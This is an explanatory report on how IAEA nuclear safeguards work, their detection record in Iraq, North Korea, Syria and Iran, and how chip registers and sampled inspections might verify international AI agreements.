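# IAEA nuclear safeguards as a model for international AI oversight

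## How the IAEA checks the nuclear material that states declare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, that promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. These checks are called safeguards. A state reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find on site. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI", an international body that would verify compliance with rules on artificial intelligence, are modelled on this system. Much of the dispute about them is about how the nuclear checks work and how small a violation they can detect.

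### The treaty bargain and the agreements under it

The system's legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. Its nuclear-weapon states are the five that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties join as states without nuclear weapons.

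According to the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to accept safeguards (Article III). In exchange, they keep the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and can expect help with it (Article IV). All parties, including the five, commit to negotiating in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI). No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially made to produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. A country that wants to buy reactors and fuel therefore has a practical reason to let inspectors in.

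The IAEA conducts inspections under a separate agreement with each state. Article III requires every state without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, wherever it is. The treaty does not require inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states, but each has signed a voluntary offer agreement under which the IAEA may safeguard facilities that the state selects. The state may later withdraw material from those facilities.

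The agency's yearly findings differ by type of agreement. According to NEI Magazine, it drew conclusions for 2024 under 182 comprehensive agreements, five voluntary offers and three older agreements limited to particular items, in India, Israel and Pakistan. It had to leave out 15 states with an outdated protocol. The best finding a state with a comprehensive agreement can receive is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For the five weapon states, whose weapons programmes are outside the system, the agency could conclude only that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards in a way the agreement allows.

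Many states with comprehensive agreements have little or no nuclear material to inspect. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 99 of them had a small quantities protocol in mid-2025, which suspends most routine safeguards procedures for such states. Thirteen still used the original 1974 text, which also suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report and the agency's right to verify anything. The agency no longer draws a conclusion for states using that text.

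### One inspection cycle

Verification of a plant begins with its design. The state sends the agency a description of the layout, the processes and the points where the operator will measure material. Inspectors then compare the description with the building, a step that NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* lists as design information verification. Inspectors already make these visits at a plant for mixed plutonium and uranium fuel in Japan, where the main building is not due for completion until 2028. Walls and pipes are easier to check during construction, before the concrete and radiation are there.

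The operator divides the plant into material balance areas, zones where it can measure everything that crosses the boundary. It keeps a ledger of receipts, shipments and stock for each area and, usually once a year, stops to take a physical inventory. Keeping, reporting and checking these records is called nuclear material accountancy. A national authority collects the operators' figures and reports changes in each area's stock to the IAEA. After every inventory, it also sends a material balance and a list of the material present.

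Inspectors then visit to check the reports. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, read serial numbers and measure a selection of the items. Some instruments measure radiation from outside a container without disturbing the contents. For greater precision, inspectors take a small sample and send it to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to one of 26 other qualified laboratories. At the Rokkasho site in Japan, samples go to an on-site laboratory. Spent reactor fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow that a viewing device can detect. The agency recently authorised a robot that carries such a device across the pond, which saves staff time and reduces their exposure to radiation.

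Most sites have no inspector present between visits, so the IAEA monitors them through containment and surveillance. A seal on a cask or a reactor component shows whether anyone has opened it. Cameras record movements, some instruments send their data to Vienna, and laser curtains at five facilities detect any intrusion into a storage area. An inspector who finds a seal intact can rely on an earlier measurement of the contents, although these devices do not measure nuclear material themselves. The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. It also reports that they maintained the record in places its inspectors had difficulty reaching, especially Ukraine.

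A broken seal, a gap in the camera record or a mismatch between figures that should agree counts as an anomaly, and inspectors first ask the operator about it. They may measure again, and the state may correct its report. If the state's information is still insufficient, the agency can ask for a special inspection in addition to the routine ones. An unresolved matter goes to the Board of Governors, the agency's body of 35 member states, which can find a state in breach and report it to the United Nations Security Council.

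Each year the agency reviews all it knows about each state and draws a conclusion. The broadest conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use, requires an Additional Protocol, an optional supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. For 2025, 75 states received this conclusion, and the agency was still evaluating 63 others with a protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). The agency can also withhold a conclusion, as it did that year for material it had been unable to verify at several Iranian facilities.

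### How much material, and how soon

The formal aim of safeguards under comprehensive agreements is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. "Timely" and "significant" had no numerical definitions until 1977, when an advisory group of outside experts proposed them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). These numbers are still in use.

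A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The time limits are based on the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. They are shorter for direct-use material, which needs no further enrichment. This category includes plutonium and highly enriched uranium (at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235).

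| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

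Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the significant quantities were far too high. The council estimated that a one-kiloton weapon takes 1 to 3 kg of plutonium, depending on the builder's skill, and a 20-kiloton weapon takes 3 to 6 kg. It proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. Cochran also found the scale uneven, because one significant quantity of uranium just at the 20% enrichment line can be enriched further to make three significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium.

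Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, argues that the agency's figure of 8 kg of plutonium should not be read as the minimum needed for a bomb, because its purpose is to set how often inspectors must visit. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, based on different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states already keep it short of funds. This explains why the IAEA's figures haven't changed, but it doesn't rebut the physical argument that a bomb could be made with less. Moore grants that if less than 8 kg is enough for a weapon, the system arguably has a gap.

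The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within one month, but it estimates that a state could turn the plutonium into bomb parts in one to three weeks. Cochran notes that in 1945 Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even detection within a week would leave too little time for the agency's Board to meet and for diplomacy to work. However, the agency's estimates assume that the state already has secret workshops ready and has built and tested every other part of the bomb. Few states would be in that position.

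The agency now tries to estimate that readiness for each country. For 45 states, it has mapped the routes each could take to obtain weapon material, sorted them by whether they would take less than two years, two to five years, or longer, and assigned more inspection effort to the faster routes. It may also relax the timeliness goals for a state that has earned the broadest conclusion. This reduces inspection work, but how safe it is depends on how well the agency can find hidden plants.

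### Plants where material flows in bulk

Accountancy is hardest where the material is a powder, a liquid or a gas. For any material balance area and any period, the check is one line of arithmetic:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and ends with 508 kg on hand. The records imply 510 kg, so 2 kg are unaccounted for. The difference should be zero in a vault of sealed cans, but it almost never is in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel and separates the plutonium. Powder clings to equipment, solution stays behind in pipes, scrap is hard to measure and every instrument has some error, so a 2 kg difference could come from these causes or from theft.

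How large must a loss be before it stands out from such noise? Take a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1%. The standard deviation of the yearly balance is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The advisory group wanted false alarms in no more than 5% of cases. For a bell-shaped error this puts the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 132 kg. For a real loss to cross that line with 95% probability, it must lie another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

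detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is almost 33 significant quantities. A state that took 80 kg would have about a 25% chance of setting off the alarm. If it took 8 kg, the chance would be about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more diversions but also cause more false alarms, which interrupt production and lead operators to ignore the system.

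Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, base their case against bulk-handling plants mainly on this. They put the smallest detectable loss at 246 kg for a plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The advisory group had asked for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of a single significant quantity. They write that the agency found it could not meet this goal and adopted a looser one based on what its instruments could do. Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists whose earlier work the paper extends, has been one of the most persistent critics on this point. The arithmetic, which is not disputed, also means that lowering the significant quantity to 4 kg or 1 kg would make no difference to such a plant's yearly balance, because measurement error limits what can be detected.

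Defenders of safeguards reply that a plant can balance its books more than once a year. If the same plant did so every week, about 160 kg would pass through in each period and the standard deviation would fall to 1.6 kg, ignoring the error in measuring material still inside the equipment. Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of slightly over 5 kg, which is less than one significant quantity. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached the same result in 1990. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full stocktaking at a large plant itself takes about a week. Weekly balances therefore have to rely on instruments that estimate the material while it is moving, and their reliability depends heavily on the accuracy of those instruments.

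Theft is harder to detect when it is gradual. Someone who removes 160 grams a week has 8 kg after 50 weeks, but each week's loss is a tenth of the standard deviation of the weekly balance. Adding up the weekly balances helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel. Over 50 weeks, the standard deviation is then about 11 kg and the detectable loss about 37 kg. If the error instead comes from a scale that reads slightly wrong all year, it doesn't cancel, and the standard deviation is again 80 kg.

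Seals and cameras help make up for gaps in the accounts, because anyone diverting material also has to get it out of the building. Some reprocessing plants have seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras that monitor the spent fuel as it moves from the pond to the cutting machine. Kuperman and colleagues agree that these are useful but say they cannot replace better accounts, because they cannot cover the many pipes, valves and pumps in between.

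Owners may also resist monitoring. In 2004, inspectors at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant found large parts of it hidden behind walls and coverings that Brazil had put up to protect its technology, and agreeing on access took months. One remedy is to plan for verification before a plant is built. Madden (2026), an IAEA safeguards evaluator writing in *Viewpoint*, argues that this spares the operator costly refitting later.

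On balance, the critics' case is stronger for large plants and slow removals, and the defenders' is stronger for sudden removals. The detectable loss depends heavily on a plant's scale, but even at a pilot plant with a tenth of the throughput, it is 26 kg at the same 1%, or three significant quantities. Few such plants exist. In 2014 Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 fuel-cycle facilities in operation worldwide, most of them for enriching uranium.

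### Facilities that hold countable items

Fuel at an ordinary power reactor is much easier to check. It comes in assemblies, which are long bundles of sealed rods with serial numbers, and each assembly is either in its place or not. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of measuring every assembly, and a short argument shows how large the sample must be.

Let f be the share of items that the state has falsified, for instance by putting dummies in place of real fuel. One randomly chosen item is genuine with probability 1 − f. If the stock is large, the chance that all of n chosen items are genuine, so that the cheat escapes, is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. Inspectors who want to catch the cheat with probability p must bring that chance down to 1 − p:

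(1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − p, and therefore n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

For a 90% chance of catching a state that has falsified 1% of its items, inspectors need n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 230 checks. The formula does not depend on the size of the stock, so 230 checks work nearly as well for 100,000 items as for 10,000, provided that the state cannot guess which ones the inspectors will pick. The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a dummy. If the instrument detects only half of them, perhaps because the state has removed only some of the fuel rods, the number of checks doubles to about 460. Better detection of such partial removals from spent fuel is one of the priorities for which the agency is seeking outside support.

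The weak point is the assumption that a state would divert a fixed share of the stock, because a bomb requires a fixed amount of material. One spent assembly from a common type of power reactor contains roughly 5 kg of plutonium, so two are enough for a significant quantity. Two assemblies are 1% of a pond of 200 but only 0.1% of a pond of 2,000. Because the sample is a large part of the stock, the number of checks has to be calculated exactly. For a 90% chance of detecting the loss, inspectors would have to check 137 assemblies in the smaller pond and nearly 1,400 in the larger one, or about 68% of a pond of any size. Seals and cameras are therefore very important at sites with countable items, because they let the agency rely on an earlier check of the whole stock.

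### The size and cost of the system

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It collected nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals. By July 2026 it was applying safeguards in 192 states, according to Madden. The field work has not grown as fast as the nuclear industry. The IAEA counted 3,136 verifications in 2023, which took 14,302 days in the field, an average of between four and five days each.

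The IAEA does this work on a modest budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million goes to nuclear verification. The agency had asked for an increase in line with prices, but its member states held the total at the 2025 figure. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* counts about 2,500 employees, including those who work on medicine, agriculture and reactor safety. The regular budget pays for inspections, but the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) acknowledges that the agency depends heavily on voluntary contributions for new instruments and methods. These contributions come largely from the governments of states that it inspects.

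## Undeclared nuclear activity: Iraq, the Additional Protocol and Iran

Accountancy, seals and cameras cover only what a state has reported. Inspectors can use them to check that a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material exists in the stated amount and place, but not that the declaration is complete. A state that mines its own uranium and enriches it in a secret plant could pass every inspection at its reported sites.

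Inspectors may miss an undeclared plant, find a violation that nobody then stops, or lose access to places they used to check. Better instruments help with detection but do little about access or enforcement, so it matters which of the three failed in each case.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked its declared research reactors and their fuel without finding any diversion. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret weapons programme. Part of this programme was close to the research facilities under safeguards, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1995). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) says this part was in buildings adjacent to declared ones.

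Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme came to light only after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. The Security Council then made Iraq accept inspections far more intrusive than any safeguards agreement allowed. Inspectors found that it had tried to enrich uranium in several ways, including with large electromagnets like those the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb.

Iraq had also planned to use its declared material. According to Baker, after the invasion of Kuwait Iraq meant to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but it dropped the plan when coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. Still, most of the programme never depended on declared material. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that catching the misuse of such material was "probably not the most important part" of the proliferation problem.

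Baker collects several explanations from experts for why the original agreements gave inspectors so little power to search, though the experts mostly offer little evidence for them. In these accounts, the negotiators expected national intelligence services to find and report secret plants, and they thought that few states could build a complete fuel cycle alone. They also considered far-reaching access politically unacceptable and knew of no good method for finding hidden plants. Iraq disproved the assumption about intelligence services, and the others became less true as technology spread and states got used to inspections.

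The agreements did allow special inspections, which could in principle take place at an undeclared site. But the agency needed the state's permission, and governments came to regard a request as proper only when the agency already had credible evidence of a violation. If the state refused, the agency could only turn to the Security Council.

Inspections were also focused on the wrong places. The agency's statute forbids it to discriminate between members, and it inspected most where there was the most nuclear material. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment observed that much of the work was therefore in Japan, Germany and Canada, which had large nuclear industries, rather than in states of greater concern.

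### What the Additional Protocol adds

The agency first used its existing rights to require design information earlier, take environmental samples and study satellite images. Wider powers needed a new legal text, and in 1997 the Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol. The protocol applies to a state only once that state brings its own version into force, and most governments do not regard doing so as a duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

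A state with a protocol has to declare much more:

- all buildings on the site of a nuclear facility, including those without nuclear material
- uranium mines and mills
- nuclear research that uses no nuclear material
- the manufacture of relevant equipment, such as centrifuges
- decommissioned facilities.

A longer declaration makes it harder to lie consistently. For example, a state without an Additional Protocol need not declare a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but holds no uranium. Under a protocol, the state must declare the workshop, and inspectors can ask where the parts went. Leaving it out of the declaration is itself strong evidence because, as Baker points out, states rarely have a peaceful reason to hide such a place.

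Inspectors can visit the additional places at 24 hours' notice, under what the protocol calls complementary access. If they are already at a site for an ordinary inspection, the notice is two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. They may also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, and if the samples do not resolve the question, they may look around and measure radiation.

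Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories search for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with a much higher share must have come from enrichment. Particles are hard to clean off walls and machines, so samples can reveal nuclear work that ended years before, but they are less useful for identifying who did it. When inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran said they came from contaminated second-hand equipment from abroad, and the agency later judged that most of them did.

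States insisted on limits to the protocol. If a state says it cannot give inspectors access to a location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for instance at a neighbouring location. The agency may not check the additional declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and it has no accounts to check at the places they cover. Above all, inspectors must first know where to go. Baker finds no process for discovering hidden plants that is as thorough and independent as the accountancy at declared ones.

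If nothing in the declarations, visits and other information suggests hidden work, the agency can draw its broader conclusion, which also covers undeclared material. Reaching that conclusion takes a long time. For 2021, by Baker's count, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force, and over the next four years the number of states with the conclusion rose only from 72 to 75. The agency cannot yet confirm that the declaration is complete for almost half of the states with a protocol, though it is not accusing them of hiding anything by keeping an evaluation open.

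### Tips from intelligence services

Baker looked at how the agency came to investigate undeclared facilities in the four states where it had done so. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence services. In Iraq, it had special powers after the war. None of the investigations started mainly from what the agency's own procedures had found, although almost all of this evidence comes from states without an Additional Protocol.

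Governments can intercept communications and recruit spies, which the IAEA cannot do, and they are much better at tracking equipment purchases. The agency adds legal access and credibility. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the IAEA took samples at North Korean facilities that the United States would almost certainly never have been able to visit. A finding by an international body also carries more weight abroad than the word of a rival government.

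The drawback is that the IAEA depends on governments that have their own interests and are sometimes wrong. In 2002 the United States and Britain claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned that November after an absence of almost four years and checked the claims. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported that aluminium tubes said to be for centrifuges were probably for rockets, and that documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. His inspectors had found no sign of a revived programme, but they could not make governments act on their findings. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks of his report, and their own search teams later found no revived programme either.

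### North Korea and Syria

North Korea is the clearest case of detection without enforcement. When its safeguards agreement came into force in 1992, it declared a small amount of plutonium from a single separation run in 1990. Part of any plutonium decays into americium, so the americium content shows when the plutonium was separated. The IAEA's samples pointed to several runs in different years, which meant North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted.

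American intelligence then pointed inspectors to two suspected waste sites. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, North Korea had at first offered inspectors visits beyond its declared sites, but this openness broke down when they pursued the discrepancy. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council, which only urged it to comply. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

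North Korea expelled the last inspectors in 2009, and since then the agency has had to monitor the country from outside. In April 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported a "rapid increase" in activity at North Korean nuclear facilities, according to Newsday (2026). A South Korean minister had said that North Korea was operating four enrichment plants.

In Syria, the IAEA detected nothing before Israel bombed a building in the desert in 2007. Western intelligence services told the agency only afterwards that the building had been a reactor. Syria denied this. It said, for example, that some imported material was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but inspectors saw from the shipping papers that it was for filtering acid. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. The agency had never used its right to demand a special inspection.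 Its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

### Iran from 2002 to the strikes of June 2025

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a plant at Arak for heavy water, which some reactors need in order to make plutonium from natural uranium. Baker finds it plausible that American intelligence had already told the agency about both sites. Either way, inspectors had not found them on their own.

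Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it without ratifying it, but stopped applying it when the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council began imposing sanctions that December, but Iran kept enriching uranium. In 2009 Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Fordow, shortly before Western leaders announced it. Iran reportedly did so only because it had learned that their intelligence services knew about the plant.

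Under the 2015 deal with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67% in exchange for sanctions relief. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again and to allow monitoring that no other state had accepted. The agency tracked uranium from the mines and mills onwards and continuously watched the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored spare ones. Such monitoring makes a secret plant much harder to supply, because its operators would need hidden sources of both uranium and centrifuges. Most of these extra measures were due to expire after 10 to 25 years.

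The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Later that year it enriched uranium to 60%, which is technically close to the 90% used in weapons.

Before that cut-off, the agency had used its wider access to request visits to three undeclared sites, acting at least partly on tips from governments. Samples from all three contained particles of processed uranium, which Iran never explained to the agency's satisfaction. On 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not cooperated with the investigation.

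On the same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but that day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential November 2026 report in which the agency admits it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets.

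### Lost access and the return to the Security Council

Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the agency in late June 2025. The agency estimated that the country then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors would normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to do so for about 17 months.

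A wider war began on 28 February 2026. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that allowed up to 60 days to negotiate a final deal. UN Geneva's *US-Iran deal* quotes Grossi welcoming the memorandum's recognition of the agency's "indispensable role". He soon announced that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but they did not resume at the bombed sites. By late August, Iran was demanding an agreed procedure for inspecting nuclear sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). By September, the fighting had flared up again.

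On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against, eight members abstaining, and one barred from voting because it had not paid its dues (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). Liechtenstein considered new sanctions unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

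Eight days later Russia and China vetoed a related American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the existing UN sanctions. Eleven of the Council's 15 members had voted for it. Russia argued that the Council resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025, so even the meeting had no legal basis, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations", as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reported. The Council discussed the Board's referral in late October, again over Russian and Chinese objections.

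Iran argues that the attackers caused the problem they complain about. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board that Iran had not suspended its obligations but that the strikes and continuing threats made safe inspections "materially impossible". Its deputy foreign minister accused the Western powers of bombing safeguarded facilities and then using the disruption as a pretext for a resolution. Iran also objects that the agency has never condemned the strikes.

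The Western case is about the missing uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's November meeting. They cited Grossi's assurance that his inspectors are ready to return and that no technical obstacle prevents it. In the previous quarter, inspectors had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

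Iran is right about how inspectors lost access, since Isfahan was bombed before a scheduled inspection could take place. Attacks on safeguarded sites also give any state a reason to be wary of telling inspectors where its material is. But the strikes cannot explain why Iran failed to account for the uranium traces, because the Board made its finding before they began. The claim that Iran never suspended its obligations is also hard to reconcile with its own law of June 2025. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) lists safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks among the reasons for that law. Requiring such a condemnation is a political condition that no safeguards agreement contains.

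The agency called the situation after the attacks "unprecedented". In its November report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it proposed a gradual return and said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Iran has not changed its position since. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, again ruled out inspections under threat of attack, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). On 7 December he said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

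### The detection record as a whole

Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None had acquired a weapon while still a member, and nothing made public by late 2026 contradicts that. Safeguards only partly explain this record. War stopped Iraq's program, an air strike stopped Syria's, and North Korea left the treaty before it tested a weapon.

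Safeguards had a very good record at declared facilities up to 2023. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive safeguards, though Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. But the IAEA can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted its enriched uranium, although there is no public evidence that it has. This is because the agency lost access, not because its measurement methods failed.

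The IAEA has a poor record of detecting secret facilities in states with only the original agreement. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built them without the agency noticing. Baker knows of no secret fuel-cycle plant in a state that also had an Additional Protocol, and he concludes that this stronger system has had no known major failure. He also calls it nearly untested, with about 25 years of use. States choose whether to accept a protocol, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

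Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon with an Additional Protocol in operation. Baker counts the discovery of uranium traces there as a success for the protocol. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. If so, inspectors found them more than 15 years after the programme ended. Iran then stopped applying the protocol before inspectors could establish what had happened.

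Any such tally leaves out programmes that nobody has discovered. Baker thinks there are probably few, because a state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has one, and new governments often expose their predecessors' secrets. Yet Israel and South Africa, two of the ten states widely believed to have built nuclear weapons, did not announce it promptly. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and admitted this only in 1993.

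## Which safeguards techniques carry over to AI chips and data centres

Nuclear inspections have worked best where inspectors could count physical objects at declared sites. Most people who design checks on AI also start with a physical object, the AI chip. Developers use thousands of these specialised processors to train and run advanced models. Training also requires data and algorithms, but Baker considers both harder to track than chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips "the fundamental substrate of AI development" and treats locating them as a basic verification task.

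TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines that TSMC needs. The main exception is China's Huawei, which has its own manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

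Inspectors could account for AI chips much as they do for fuel assemblies, by checking that each serial-numbered item is in its place. A register of chips would therefore have none of the measurement error that hampers accountancy at reprocessing plants, where plutonium is in solution.

### A register of chips

Baker works out how states could keep and verify such a register, mostly with methods that nuclear inspectors already use. He offers it as a demonstration, not a recommendation. In his hypothetical agreement, every leading-edge AI chip has a unique identifier. Each state tells an international body which chips it has, where they are and which machines on its territory can make them. Chips of data-centre quality are allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and facilities that destroy old chips, except when briefly in transit between them.

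Verification would begin at the chip factories. Instruments on the production machines would measure output, and monitors at the exits would check what leaves, as American and Soviet monitors once did at each other's missile plants. Inspectors would check that the building matches its declared design and that the factory's purchasing of materials is consistent with its declared production.

At a data centre, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the declared list and ask the operator to show them those chips. They would confirm that each chip is there and that nobody has tampered with it. They would also count the chips in the server rooms, to find any not on the list, and leave cameras running between visits. When a chip reaches the end of its life, inspectors could watch its destruction, or the owner could store it until it is obsolete, which happens fairly quickly. Epoch AI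 found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release.

Everywhere else, the system would depend on satellite images, purchasing records, tips and challenge inspections, which are on-demand visits to suspicious sites. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against the use of many chips at undeclared locations and three against tampering at declared ones. He tentatively judges the whole system highly reliable, because similar methods have worked well in nuclear arms control. The nuclear record supports this judgement more strongly for declared sites than for hidden ones, which inspectors found mostly through intelligence tips.

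The register would also need a complete starting list, because random checks against a declared list cannot reveal chips that were never on it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. To compile a complete list, inspectors would have to reconstruct past deliveries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* attempts this from financial reports, company statements and press coverage, and the top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom. An agency that could read the manufacturers' order books should be able to produce more precise estimates.

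### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Baker estimates the work with the sampling rule that applies to fuel assemblies. Let N be the number of chips in the world, M the number that a serious violation requires, p the desired chance of detection and F the number of inspection rounds per year. Then:

checks per year = F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

For a 90% chance of detection and a small M/N, this is close to 2.3 × F × N/M. Baker assumes one round a year and 2.5 billion chips, a figure he chose to be far above actual production. Because the result depends on the ratio of N to M, current numbers change it a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million chips had shipped by late 2025. On the size of a frontier training run, Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

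| Chips in the world | Chips needed for a violation | Checks per year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion (Baker's assumption) | 100,000 | about 58,000 |
| 2.5 billion (Baker's assumption) | 10,000 | about 580,000 |
| 20 million (late 2025) | 100,000 | about 460 |
| 20 million (late 2025) | 10,000 | about 4,600 |

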